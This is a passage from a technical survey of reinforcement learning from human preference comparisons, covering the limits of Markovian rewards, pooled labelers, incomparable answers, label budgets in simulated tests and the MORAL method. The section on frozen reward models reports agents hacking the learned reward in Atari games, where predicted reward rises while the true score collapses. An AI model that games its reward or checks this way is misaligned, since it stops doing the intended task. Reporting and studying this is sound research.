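| Policy | Kitchen | Bedroom | Weighted sum, with weight w on the kitchen | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen only | 10 | 0 | 10w | 0 |
| Bedroom only | 0 | 10 | 10(1 − w) | 0 |
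| Both rooms | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Stay on the charger | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so one of the two extreme policies always scores at least 5. Cleaning both rooms always scores 4, so it never ranks first, whatever the weights. But neither extreme policy beats it in both rooms, and an owner who judges each day by the worse room would choose it.

The robot could also alternate, cleaning the kitchen one day and the bedroom the next. Each room then averages 5, which is better than 4, but the two rooms are never clean on the same day. Someone who cares only about long-run averages should prefer alternating, but not someone who has guests every evening.

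For the owner with guests, a reward at the end of each day equal to the lower of the two returns solves the problem. Cleaning both rooms then earns 4 a day, and alternating earns nothing. This reward is still a single number, but it depends on the whole day rather than on separate steps. To learn it from comparisons, the reward model would have to take the whole day as input, and labelers would have to compare whole days. DRLHP instead scores single steps and shows labelers short clips. A reward model that scores a complete response from a language model could, in principle, reward balance within that response.

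Even a score for the whole day fails if the owner wants to maximize the lower of the two long-run averages. Under that goal, alternating between the rooms (5) is better than cleaning both every day (4), which is better than always cleaning the same one (0). But if a daily score ranks cleaning either room alone below cleaning both, it must also rank alternating below cleaning both, because the average score for alternating lies between the scores for cleaning each room alone. The goal violates the independence axiom, so by von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, no single utility can represent it.

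Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved a general result for rewards that depend only on the current step. Take several such rewards and any rule that ranks all policies by their expected returns on them. If a single Markovian reward produces the same ranking, then some weighted sum of the original rewards produces it too. They list four rules that fail this test except in degenerate cases:

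- maximizing the worst of the returns;
- putting one objective strictly first and using the next only to break ties;
- counting how many objectives reach a threshold;
- maximizing one objective while keeping another above a threshold.

The second rule describes the expert in Peschl and colleagues' example, who always put saving people ahead of fighting the fire. A large enough weight on saving people can imitate this rule in a small world, where nonzero differences in return have a minimum size. But it cannot reproduce the rule for every policy, because policies that act partly at random can differ by arbitrarily small amounts in the expected number of people saved.

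Skalse and Abate explain that the failures arise because the best action can depend on past rewards. A robot meant to raise the lower of two reward totals should choose its next action according to which total is lower so far. But if the reward is Markovian and the state doesn't record past rewards, there is always an optimal policy that ignores them.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* discusses a simple example of the same difficulty. In a version adapted to the robot, the owner wants it to vacuum in one room and mop in the other, and doesn't care which room gets which. Let V₁ and M₁ be the rewards for vacuuming and mopping in the first room, and V₂ and M₂ the rewards in the second. Both mixed plans should beat both plans that do the same job in each room, so V₁ + M₂ and M₁ + V₂ must each exceed V₁ + V₂ and M₁ + M₂. This is impossible, because the two mixed plans add up to the same total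 as the other two. The difficulty disappears if the state includes what the robot did in the first room. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), where the original example comes from, also gives efficient algorithms that decide whether a Markovian reward can express a given task and construct one if it can. They assume a known environment with finitely many states.

These results depend on what it means to express a task. Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank all policies correctly. If the reward only has to make one chosen policy the best, a Markovian reward always exists as long as that policy always takes the same action in a given state, because the designer can reward exactly those actions. Skalse and Abate reject this weaker requirement because agents rarely find the best policy in a complex environment, so the ranking of imperfect policies matters. The weaker requirement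 also helps little when learning from comparisons, since a designer who already knew the right policy would not need a labeler.

They prove a similar result about risk. Suppose the owner prefers a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model this preference by applying a curved utility function to the return. For discount factors of at least 0.5, no Markovian reward can reproduce such a curve over all possible trajectories. *Reward is enough* claims that a single reward can represent aversion to risk, but it allows that reward to depend on the entire history. The claim can hold for such rewards and still fail for the step-by-step rewards that DRLHP learns.

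How much a weighted sum loses in practice depends on the returns available. In the example with two rooms, the owner with guests loses everything, because the lower return falls from 4 to 0. If cleaning both rooms returned 6 and 6, equal weights would select that option and the owner would lose nothing. Skalse and Abate leave open whether the loss can be bounded in general.

### What happens when labelers are pooled

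Now suppose that a single reward model learns from many labelers instead of one, and that 60% of them always prefer option A while 40% always prefer option B. The Bradley-Terry formula reproduces this split when A's score exceeds B's by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41.

An agent that maximizes the score will always choose A, whether the gap is 0.41 or 4, so the minority gets nothing it wants even though it gave 40% of the answers. The fitted scores still contain the split, but maximizing them discards it. An agent that instead chose each option with probability proportional to exp(score) would choose A 60% of the time.

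One group always prefers A and the other never does, so any single score mispredicts the chance of preferring A by at least 50 percentage points for one of them. The pooled prediction fits the smaller group worse. At 60%, it is off by 40 points for the majority and 60 for the minority, and with a 90/10 split it is off by 10 and 90. One could instead learn a separate reward for each group and train the agent to maximize the return of whichever group is worst off, although Skalse and Abate showed that a single Markovian reward cannot express this objective.

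*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes the problem as one of hidden context, meaning anything that affects the labelers' answers but isn't an input to the reward model. Examples are the labeler's identity and the criterion in use, as when a developer merges some labelers' judgments of helpfulness with others' judgments of harmlessness. Hidden context can therefore come from one labeler whose criteria change as well as from several labelers who disagree.

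The main example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. The company asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. This helps the majority slightly and harms the students who need the money.

The comparisons count each answer equally, however much the person cares. Suppose that 80% of users value other content at 1 and information about the grant at 0, while 20% value the grant information at 20 and other content at 0. On average, the grant information is worth 4 and the other content 0.8. But 80% of the comparisons favor the other content, so the reward model scores it higher by ln 4, or about 1.39.

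Skalse and Abate recall a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi that is a classic defense of adding up people's utilities. If each person's preferences and the group's preferences all follow utility functions, and the group is indifferent whenever every member is, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. A single score can therefore represent a group in a principled way. However, pooled comparisons generally produce a different score, because they lose the strengths of preference that the weighted sum depends on.

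Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned scores rank options by Borda count, a voting rule. They define an option's Borda count as the average probability that a labeler prefers it to the other options. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give each option any score. DRLHP doesn't draw its pairs uniformly at random, so the result is at most an approximation there.

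Borda count doesn't always favor the majority. Suppose 60% of labelers rank three options A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The probabilities of winning each comparison are then:

| Option | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.2 |

Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these data puts B's score about 0.3 above A's, although 60% of labelers prefer A to B. If C had never appeared in the comparisons, A would have scored higher. The learned ranking of two options can therefore depend on which other options the developer included.

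Labelers can exploit this. If the majority falsely claims to prefer C to B, B's average drops to 0.4 and C's rises to 0.5, so A wins with 0.6. Siththaranjan and colleagues derive this kind of incentive to misreport from known results about voting. Labelers have the incentive only if they know roughly how others will answer and care about the outcome, which may be more true of a product's users than of contractors paid by the hour.

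Numerical ratings would preserve the strength of preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting utilities by least squares converges to the average utility when context is hidden. In the grant example, this would rank the grant information first. But ratings require a common scale, which comparisons were meant to avoid. They propose keeping the comparisons but estimating a distribution of possible scores for each option. The developer can take a wide distribution as a warning that people disagree or that criteria conflict, though someone still has to decide what to do about it.

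### When labelers decline to choose

All of these models assume completeness, which fails when a labeler cannot rank two clips. Drago and colleagues argue that the "can't tell" answers DRLHP discards are informative because they can show where objectives conflict. In their setting, the labeler can answer that the first clip is better, the second is better, the two are equally good, or they are incomparable.

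They distinguish two causes of incomparability: the labeler may find the clip or the question unclear, or may fully understand both clips and see a conflict between them. Their model covers only the second. It gives the trajectory in each clip a list of utilities, one per objective, and the labeler's answer depends on the differences between the two lists. In a sensible model, a clear preference should be the most likely answer when one trajectory is far better on every objective. "Equally good" should be most likely when all the differences are zero, and "incomparable" when each trajectory is far better than the other on some objective.

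Drago and colleagues prove that no model with these properties has a convex loss when there are two or more objectives. A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, so any minimum that training finds is the lowest there is. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss is convex in the difference between the two scores. The problem with two objectives appears in pairs where the first clip is better by x on cleaning and worse by x on care. When x is large, whether positive or negative, the objectives conflict and "incomparable" should be the most likely answer. When x is 0, the clips are equal and "equally good" should be the most likely answer.

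In a natural model, the loss for the answer "incomparable" is therefore low at both ends of this line and higher in the middle, so it is not convex. A model could avoid this by giving "incomparable" the same probability all along the line, but then the losses for the other three answers cannot all be convex. The lack of convexity matters less than it may seem for a deep reward model, because its loss is not convex in the network's weights even with ordinary comparisons.

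Drago and colleagues propose a multi-objective version of the Bradley-Terry model. Let δ be the list of utility differences between the first trajectory and the second, and d the number of objectives. Each answer gets a score:

- first better: half the sum of the entries of δ;
- second better: minus half that sum;
- equally good: a constant α;
- incomparable: γ × √d × (standard deviation of the entries of δ) + β.

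The probability of each answer is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all four scores. The standard deviation measures how unevenly the objectives differ, γ sets how sensitive the labeler is to that unevenness, and α and β set the labeler's general tendency to answer "equally good" or "incomparable". With one objective and no "incomparable" answer, this becomes an older model that allows ties. Removing ties as well gives the Bradley-Terry model.

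As an example, take three trajectories whose utilities are the cleaning and care returns of the vacuum cleaner's policies: 9 and 2 for Hurried, 6 and 7 for Careful, and 5 and 3 for Erratic. With α = 0.5, β = 0 and γ = 0.5, the model predicts:

| Pair | Differences | First better | Second better | Equally good | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried and Careful | 3, −5 | 1.7% | 12.6% | 7.6% | 78.1% |
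| Careful and Erratic | 1, 4 | 72.5% | 0.5% | 9.8% | 17.2% |

The second row shows a weakness of the model. Careful is better on both objectives, but "incomparable" still gets 17.2% because the two advantages differ in size. As Drago and colleagues acknowledge, the standard deviation reflects the sizes of the differences but not whether their signs conflict. With two or three objectives, limiting γ ensures that a clear preference is always more likely than "incomparable" when one option is better on every objective. With four or more, no value of γ does this while meeting the earlier requirements.

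Drago and colleagues then ask which utilities one could recover if one knew the answer probabilities exactly. One can always recover the sum of the utilities, up to a constant shift. How far one can recover the individual objectives depends on how many there are.

With one objective, there is only the sum. A second objective adds two ambiguities. The answers don't show which objective is which, so the learned "cleaning" score may actually represent care. They also don't determine the size of the conflict, because a larger conflict with a lower sensitivity to it (γ) can have the same effect. For example, differences of 3 and −5 with γ = 0.5 give exactly the same probabilities as 7 and −9 with γ = 0.25.

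With three or more objectives, infinitely many sets of utilities fit equally well, even if γ is known. The model depends only on the sum and standard deviation of the utility differences, and many different lists share both. For instance, differences of 3, 0 and 0 have the same sum and standard deviation as −1, 2 and 2. In the first case one trajectory is better on one objective and worse on none, while in the second the objectives conflict. More comparisons would not reveal which description is true, because one can apply the same transformation to every trajectory.

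Some of this ambiguity doesn't affect the choice of policy. A policy that maximizes the sum of the learned utilities also maximizes the true sum. With two objectives, Drago and colleagues recommend setting γ at or above the labeler's true value. Maximizing a weighted sum of the learned utilities then gives policies that are optimal for some weighted sum of the true utilities, but it may miss policies that strongly favor one objective. With three objectives, the resulting policies are Pareto-optimal when the weights are close to equal, but only approximately Pareto-optimal when the weights are more extreme.

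These guarantees rest on strong assumptions. Utilities must be linear in a known list of features, much as in the methods before DRLHP, and the designer must know the number of objectives. Finding the smallest number of objectives that explains a set of preferences is computationally hard in general. Identifying the utilities also requires varied comparisons. For ten features, they must include at least 55 distinct feature differences. The labeler must answer as the model describes, and choose "incomparable" because the objectives conflict rather than because a clip is confusing. The paper illustrates the theory in a small grid world, which cannot show whether people answer this way.

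If training finds the lowest possible loss, the error in the predicted answer probabilities shrinks as comparisons accumulate. If it stops at another minimum, the bound on this error includes an extra term that grows with the share of incomparable answers and doesn't shrink with more data. For two objectives, Drago and colleagues give a procedure that finds the lowest loss by solving a finite number of convex problems, but they leave the case of three objectives open.

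## Simulated tests: how many comparisons one task needs

The usual baseline for judging a query budget is an agent that trains directly on the scripted teacher's hidden reward. If another agent performs as well with 700 comparisons, then 700 are enough for that task, at least with a teacher that never makes mistakes. Each task in this section's tests has a single hidden reward.

### Robots and Atari games

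Christiano and colleagues started with eight simulated robot tasks, from balancing a pendulum to making a four-legged "ant" walk. They tried 350, 700 and 1,400 scripted answers, with five runs for each number. With 700 answers, the agents did nearly as well on all eight tasks as agents trained on the true reward, though their results were less stable. With 1,400, they did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. This may be because the learned reward is higher for any behavior that usually comes before high reward, so the agent gets useful feedback earlier.

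The hidden rewards on these robots are simple second-degree polynomials of quantities such as position and speed. Christiano and colleagues note that a simpler reward model could have handled them.

Atari games took thousands of answers. The paper gives the same budgets of scripted answers for Atari as for the robot tasks (350, 700 and 1,400), but this looks like an error carried over from those tasks, because the same passage discusses results with 3,300 labels and later tests use 5,500. Ibarz and colleagues, three of whom also worked on DRLHP, list its Atari budgets as 3,300 and 5,500.

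On BeamRider and Pong, agents trained with 3,300 labels matched or nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. On Seaquest and Q*bert they got near that level but learned more slowly. On Space Invaders and Breakout they improved a lot but never reached it. Enduro, a driving game, was hard even with the true reward, because an agent that drives at random rarely passes another car. According to Ibarz and colleagues, going from 3,300 to 5,500 labels raised the Q*bert score from 5,000 to 13,000 but did not improve the scores on BeamRider, Breakout and Pong.

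### What each part of the method contributed

Christiano and colleagues also changed one part of the method at a time, using 700 scripted labels on the robots and about 5,500 on Atari:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Random pairs instead of pairs chosen by disagreement | Better on some tasks |
| One network instead of three, with random pairs | The paper draws no conclusion |
| No penalty on large weights | The paper draws no conclusion |
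| All labels collected at the start | Poor, with some bizarre behavior |
| Single steps instead of clips (robots only) | Much worse for the same number of comparisons |
| Exact reward totals for clips instead of comparisons | Much worse on the robots, mixed on Atari |

The last result is surprising because an exact total contains more information than a comparison. Christiano and colleagues attribute it to the robots' rewards, which vary so much in size that a network has trouble predicting them. With comparisons, the network only has to predict which total is larger. On Atari, where they had removed this problem by reducing each reward to little more than its sign, neither kind of label was consistently better.

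The failure with early labels is easiest to see in Pong, where a player who misses the ball gives the opponent a point. When all the labels came from the start of training, some agents learned to return every ball but not to score, so the same rally repeated endlessly. Christiano and colleagues believed the reward model had captured only part of the true reward.

The missing part was probably the reward for winning points. An untrained agent misses most balls and hardly ever scores, so labels on early clips can teach the model that missing is bad, but not much about winning. If labeling continues throughout training, later clips show long rallies once the agent stops missing, and the teacher can then favor the rallies that the agent wins.

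### Adding demonstrations

A teacher can judge only what the clips show, so a clumsy agent wastes labels. Ibarz and colleagues tried to fix this by giving the agent a head start on nine Atari games. Six came from the earlier tests. The other three, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, are hard to explore, and an agent may play for a very long time without scoring.

An expert game tester recorded three to nine episodes of each game. The agent first learned to imitate the recordings and then trained on a reward model fitted to comparisons of 25-step clips. The full budget was 6,800 labels, 500 of them collected before training began, and the reduced budgets were 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133. Each run lasted 50 million steps. In some runs, extra labels were generated automatically by pairing clips of the agent's first attempts with clips from the recordings and marking the recording as better.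 This added 1,000 comparisons to the full budget without further input from the teacher.

Combining comparisons with demonstrations beat imitation alone on every game except Private Eye, and on most games even the smallest number of comparisons was enough to do so. Comparisons alone led to no progress on Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. On Q*bert, 1,133 comparisons with demonstrations did better than 6,800 without. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, helped significantly. On Enduro, the demonstrations hurt performance because the expert played rather badly.

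Ibarz and colleagues compared the full budget, with demonstrations and automatic labels, with the same learning algorithm trained on the true reward:

| Game | Learned reward | True reward | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 4,100 | 5,170 | 79% |
| Breakout | 85 | 310 | 27% |
| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 | 62% |
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 | 33% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 | 65% |
| Pong | 19 | 11 | above 100% |
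| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 | 122% |
| Q*bert | 14,000 | 21,800 | 64% |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 | 4% |

The agents trained on the true reward had a large advantage because they received that reward at every step, whereas the comparisons covered at most 340,000 of the 50 million steps.

Results were worst on Seaquest, for reasons that more labels might not have fixed. The player commands a submarine that shoots enemies, collects divers and must surface before its air runs out. The agent never learned to surface, because the extra time spent shooting outweighed the small penalty for the end of a game. Bringing a full load of divers to the surface also earns far more than shooting an enemy, but Ibarz and colleagues found that the comparisons did not capture this difference accurately.

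The number of labels needed depends on the learning algorithm as well as the task, so a figure such as "5,500 labels for Atari" describes only one algorithm on one set of games. Without demonstrations, Ibarz and colleagues' agents scored 1,600 on Enduro with 6,800 labels, while those of Christiano and colleagues scored about zero with 5,500. On Beamrider, Ibarz and colleagues' agents scored lower, with 3,000 points against 10,000.

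### Exploiting a frozen reward model

Ibarz and colleagues then took the reward model from the best run on each game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agents had a finished model from the beginning, but they did not do significantly better on any game than agents that had trained alongside the model. They did much worse on Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward kept rising while the game score collapsed.

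One cause is timing. The learned reward agreed with the true reward better over 1,000 steps than over 25, so it could come slightly before or after the event that earns points. An agent might exploit this by repeating the actions that lead up to the event without scoring.

When labels keep arriving, the exploit appears in the clips, the teacher marks it as worse, and its labels correct the model. Ibarz and colleagues saw lasting exploitation only with frozen models, although scores sometimes dropped temporarily in ordinary runs, especially when labels were noisy. They conclude that continued feedback prevents reward hacking in Atari games. But the scripted teacher may make exploits look easier to correct than they are, because it reads the true score and so recognizes every one, while a person would have to notice them in clips of less than two seconds.

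### Getting more from each label

*PEBBLE* reduces the waste at the start of training without using demonstrations. Before the teacher answers any questions, the agent explores for 10,000 steps and is rewarded for reaching states far from those it has already visited, measured by the distance to a nearby stored state. The first clips then show a range of movements instead of random twitching, so the teacher's answers distinguish between them better.

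The method also reuses old experience by relabeling it with up-to-date rewards. In a test with 1,400 labels on a four-legged walking robot, relabeling alone improved results significantly, and adding exploration improved them further.

On three simulated walking and running tasks, one method matched training on the true reward with 1,400 labels. A reimplementation of DRLHP with a newer learning algorithm did worse than the same algorithm trained on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 labels. Christiano and colleagues used 700 labels, but with different versions of the tasks and another algorithm, so the results don't conflict. They do show that the number of labels needed in one setup is a poor guide to the number needed in another. Part of the first method's advantage came from exploration, since adding it to the reimplementation improved results on two of the three tasks.

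Robot-arm tasks needed more labels. On Meta-World, a collection of simulated tasks such as opening a window, *PEBBLE* matched the performance of training on the true reward with up to 10,000 labels on four tasks and up to 50,000 on the two hardest. The clips had 10 steps instead of 50, so each label covered less behavior.

*SURF* builds on this method by creating training examples the teacher never labeled. When the reward model predicts the answer to an unlabeled pair with high confidence, the program treats the prediction as the teacher's answer. The program also cuts shorter pieces out of labeled clips and keeps the original label. Both steps reduced the number of labels needed on walking and robot-arm tasks. Ibarz and colleagues had tried another way of learning from unlabeled clips in Atari games, with little improvement.

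Cropping assumes that the preference holds for most parts of a clip, which is reasonable for a robot that runs steadily. But if a labeler rejected a clip because the robot toppled a vase in the last step, a crop that ends earlier is still labeled worse, and the model learns to penalize whatever came before the accident. Confident predictions carry a similar risk, because a model that has not yet learned about vases may be confidently wrong about them.

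### Teachers that make mistakes

The results so far come almost entirely from teachers that always prefer the clip with more reward. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark with five imperfect teachers as well, each with one flaw:

- Stochastic: answers according to the Bradley-Terry model, so it errs mostly on close pairs.
- Mistaken: gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, however obvious the right one is.
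- Skipping: declines to answer when neither clip shows enough reward.
- Equal: calls a pair a tie when the totals are close.
- Myopic: counts each earlier step 10% less than the next one, so the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry about 65% of the weight.

The benchmark has two walking tasks, with 500 to 2,000 labels, and two robot-arm tasks, with 10,000 or 20,000. Lee and colleagues divided each agent's return by that of an agent trained on the true reward, except on the arm tasks, where they compared success rates. The two methods they tested, *PEBBLE* and the reimplemented DRLHP, did fairly well with the skipping and equal teachers but often poorly with the stochastic and mistaken teachers. The drop in performance varied by task, and Lee and colleagues do not summarize it in a single number.

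On the four-legged robot, the skipping and equal teachers even led to better results than the perfect one. This may be because forcing a choice between two nearly identical clips teaches the reward model distinctions that do not matter. If so, letting labelers skip a comparison or declare a tie can improve the results as well as save them effort.

A standard remedy for wrong labels is to replace the target of 1 with 0.95 and the target of 0 with 0.05, but this helped only marginally. DRLHP similarly assumes that 10% of answers are random, but it adjusts the predicted probability instead of the label, so the test does not show whether DRLHP's version works. A teacher that answers at random 10% of the time is also wrong only 5% of the time, half as often as the mistaken teacher.

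Lee and colleagues also tested two practices from earlier work. Asking about pairs on which the model was uncertain helped on the four-legged robot, whereas the results from 2017 and 2018 were mixed. Asking more questions early in training, as DRLHP does, made no large difference compared with asking at a constant rate.

### Ten labels or ten thousand

Label budgets in 2026 range from ten to several thousand, largely because the agents start with different amounts of information. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used only ten comparisons of 50-step clips per task. Its agent learns from a set of existing recordings instead of exploring. For the Meta-World tasks, the set contained 1,000 trajectories without rewards. A hand-written program for the task, with random noise added, produced 50 of them. The other 950 came from a variant that chose a random action 80% of the time.

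With so few questions, the choice of pairs matters a great deal. The method trains several reward models and, for each one, a value function that estimates the total reward still to come. It then picks the pair of clips on which two value functions disagree most about the difference in value. If one function puts A ahead by 5 and another puts B ahead by 3, the disagreement is 8. Yang and colleagues argue that choosing pairs by disagreement about rewards alone can waste questions on situations that no good policy would ever enter. On a peg-insertion task, choosing by value scored 79.0 and choosing by reward scored 9.7. On an easier reaching task, the scores were 88.0 and 86.6.

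The method also plans less far ahead where the value functions disagree, which limits the damage from rewards that the model overestimates. On the ten main Meta-World tasks, it scores 67 on average, where 0 is random behavior and 100 is expert behavior. The next best method averages 57, and a method that picks pairs by disagreement between reward models averages about 30.

The ten comparisons explain only part of this performance. Yang and colleagues also trained agents on the same recordings with every reward set to zero. On a pushing task, these agents scored 57.5, against 59.1 with ten comparisons. Algorithms that learn from recordings stay close to the recorded behavior, so they can do fairly well with no information about the goal. On other tasks, the comparisons clearly mattered. They raised the score from 29.0 to 78.5 for sweeping and from 7.6 to 59.4 for pushing a coffee cup.

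More comparisons helped up to a point. On a task with a hammer, the score was 38.1 with zero rewards, 50.3 with ten comparisons, 79.1 with 30 and 79.9 with 100. A theorem in the paper, for an idealized version of the method, shows a similar pattern. It limits the agent's shortfall to the sum of two terms. The first shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes about four times as many. The second depends on the recordings, and more comparisons don't reduce it.

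An agent that starts without recordings needs far more comparisons. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used between 500, for closing a door, and 10,000, for using a hammer, all with 10-step clips. Its agent learns to predict what its actions will do, simulates possible trajectories, and favors those with high predicted reward or high uncertainty. It therefore tries behavior that the reward model can't yet score reliably, which the teacher can then judge.

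Across ten Meta-World tasks, the agent's success rate averaged 76% over the course of training, compared with 61% to 63% for three other methods. Agents that learn faster score higher on this average, so it does not show how good the final agents were. It also does not show that the method needs fewer labels for the same result, although the method remained effective on two tasks with smaller label budgets. Turning off either the component for uncertainty about the effects of actions or the rule for choosing pairs reduced the average the most, to about 70%. Turning off the bonus for uncertainty about the reward reduced it only to 75.5%.

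Success rates on the hardest tasks stay low even with thousands of labels. On a task that requires sweeping an object into a hole, Nabail and colleagues reached 36% with 5,000 labels, almost the same as an older method's 35.5%. On a hammer task, they reached 30% with 10,000 labels. Yang and colleagues used only 30 labels. Their scores and these success rates measure different things, but the difference in label counts suggests that many of the labels in online training go to an agent's early, bad behavior. A method without a reward model can need even more answers. Assmus and colleagues' robot experiments used millions of simulated ones.

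### The budgets compared

| Study | Task | Clip length (steps) | Labels | Compared with training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Eight robot tasks | 15–60 | 700 | Nearly equal |
| Christiano and colleagues | Eight robot tasks | 15–60 | 1,400 | Slightly better |
| Christiano and colleagues | BeamRider, Pong | 25 | 3,300 | Equal or close |
| Ibarz and colleagues | Nine Atari games, with demonstrations | 25 | 6,800, plus 1,000 automatic | 4% to above 100%, median 64% |
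| *PEBBLE* | Three walking and running tasks | 50 | 1,400 | Equal |
| *PEBBLE* | Four robot-arm tasks | 10 | Up to 10,000 | Equal |
| *PEBBLE* | Two harder robot-arm tasks | 10 | Up to 50,000 | Equal |
| Lee and colleagues | Two walking tasks | 50 | 500–2,000 | Fairly good with correct labels, often poor with wrong ones |
| Lee and colleagues | Two robot-arm tasks | 25 | 10,000–20,000 | Fairly good with correct labels, often poor with wrong ones |
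| Yang and colleagues | Ten robot-arm tasks, from recordings | 50 | 10 | No such baseline; 18 to 102 on a scale where 100 is expert |
| Nabail and colleagues | Ten robot-arm tasks | 10 | 500–10,000 | No such baseline; 76% average success during training |

The amount of behavior the teacher sees per label depends on clip length. A comparison of two 50-step clips shows 100 steps, while one of two 10-step clips shows 20. The 1,400 labels for walking therefore cover 140,000 steps and the 10,000 labels for the hammer cover 200,000, so the gap between the tasks is much smaller in steps than in labels.

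### What a scripted teacher cannot show

Simulated answers take no human time, so these tests don't show how long a person would need to label many pairs. Ibarz and colleagues assume that a person labels 750 pairs an hour. At that rate, 700 labels take just under an hour and 50,000 take 67 hours, not counting any slowdown from boredom or fatigue.

A scripted teacher also detects differences that people miss. In Enduro, points depend on the car's speed, so the scripted teacher picks the higher-scoring clip even when two clips differ by a single point. In Q*bert, the player scores by changing the color of tiles. The reward model trained on scripted answers distinguished short clips with one changed tile from those with two, but the model trained on people's answers did not.

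People may want something other than the hidden reward. Contractors who labeled clips for Ibarz and colleagues penalized deaths in Montezuma's Revenge, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. Between 5% and 10% of their answers were mistakes. Adding mistakes at these rates to scripted answers did little harm on most games but considerable harm on Montezuma's Revenge. Random error alone therefore doesn't explain the weaker results on Pong and Breakout.

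A scripted teacher also cannot reveal a fault in its own reward. *PEBBLE* reports that the standard reward for a two-legged walking robot gives full marks to an agent that moves on one leg. A teacher that answers from this reward would approve of that gait, and the test would count as a success. With 200 answers from a person, the robot learned to use both legs.

An agent can nearly match the total return without learning everything the reward contains. Suppose 95% of a cleaning robot's return comes from picking up dirt and 5% from leaving vases intact. A robot that ignores the vases can reach 95% of the return of one trained on the true reward, and in most of these tests that would count as nearly equal.

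## Simulated tests: when objectives compete

An agent can earn a high total return while ignoring one objective, so tests with competing objectives need a separate score for each. Peschl and colleagues ran DRLHP on one such task, Emergency, the grid with a fire and six lost people. They compared DRLHP with their own method, MORAL, which learns separate rewards and uses comparisons only to weigh them against each other.

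### Rewards from demonstrations, weights from comparisons

MORAL first infers a reward function from an expert's demonstrations by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. An agent learns to imitate the expert while a network learns to tell the agent's steps from the expert's, and the network's outputs become the reward function. If there are several experts, MORAL repeats this for each one. The learned rewards and any that the designer writes by hand form a reward vector.

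The second stage estimates the weights by keeping a probability distribution over them. At the start, all non-negative weight vectors of length up to 1 are equally likely. After the labeler compares two whole trajectories, the program uses the Bradley-Terry formula to calculate how probable the labeler's answer was under each candidate set of weights. It then uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the weights that made that answer most likely.

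Suppose two settings of the weights are equally likely: 0.8 for the fire and 0.2 for people, or the reverse. Trajectory A returns 1 for the fire and 4 for people, and trajectory B returns 4 and 2. If the fire has the larger weight, the weighted sums are 1.6 for A and 3.6 for B, and the labeler prefers A with a probability of 11.9%. If people have the larger weight, the sums are 3.4 and 2.4, and the probability is 73.1%. If the labeler chooses A, the probability that people have the larger weight rises to 0.731 / (0.731 + 0.119), or 86%. The agent then trains on the average weights, now about 0.28 for the fire and 0.72 for people.

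To choose a question, the program searches recent trajectories for a pair that should rule out many candidate weights whichever way the labeler answers. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this is the pair whose average predicted probability is closest to 50%. In the example the average was 42.5%, close enough to 50% to make the question worth asking.

The comparisons therefore have to settle only one number per objective. What a rescue looks like is something the reward functions already contain.

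### The result on the Emergency grid

With a labeler who puts rescues first and uses time on the fire only to break ties, averages over three runs were:

| | MORAL | DRLHP |
|---|---|---|
| People saved, out of six | 5.76 | 5.62 |
| Steps spent on the fire | 40.1 | 12.3 |
| Comparisons | 25 | 1,000 |
| Demonstrations | 50 | None |
| Rewards written by hand | Fire | None |
| Training steps | 6 million, half of them for the first stage | 12 million |

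The difference in people saved is about as large as the variation between runs, but the difference in time on the fire is much larger than its variation, which was about 3 steps for both methods. DRLHP learned the labeler's top priority and did badly on the other, although MORAL's result shows that an agent had time for both.

In *Aligning AI with Human Norms*, the thesis behind the paper, Peschl (2021) also varied the number of comparisons MORAL received. With 5 comparisons, the agent mostly saved people. With 10 it spent some time on the fire, and with 25 it came close to the best available policy. Making up to 30% of the answers random did not significantly change the average result, though results varied more between runs. Randomly chosen comparisons worked about as well as selected ones, except when Peschl multiplied the fire reward by ten.

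### Forgetting or weak evidence

Peschl and colleagues attribute DRLHP's result to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses something it has learned while training on something new. In their explanation, updating the single reward model to value rescues erased what it had learned about the fire. This is consistent with their finding that DRLHP first learned to work on the fire and began saving people only after many comparisons.

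But the labeling rule alone could produce the same order. An untrained agent saves few people, so many early pairs are tied on the number saved and their labels depend on the fire. As the agent starts to save people, more labels depend on how many it saves. The agent also cannot fight the fire while escorting someone, so spending less time on the fire does not by itself show forgetting.

The number of labels about the fire depends on how often pairs tied. If the number of people saved were spread evenly from zero to six, one pair in seven would tie, or about 143 of 1,000. Near the end of training, if every run saved either five or six people and the average was 5.62, about 53% of pairs would tie. The true number probably lies between these figures, so DRLHP may have received more labels about the fire than MORAL received in total.

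However, DRLHP had to learn far more from the labels than MORAL did. MORAL already had a correct reward for fighting the fire and only had to decide how much weight to give it. DRLHP did not see that reward, so it had to work out from whole trajectories which steps counted as fighting the fire. The untied labels may also have misled it. If runs that save more people leave less time for the fire, the preferred trajectory will often contain fewer steps at the fire, and the model may lower the reward for those steps.

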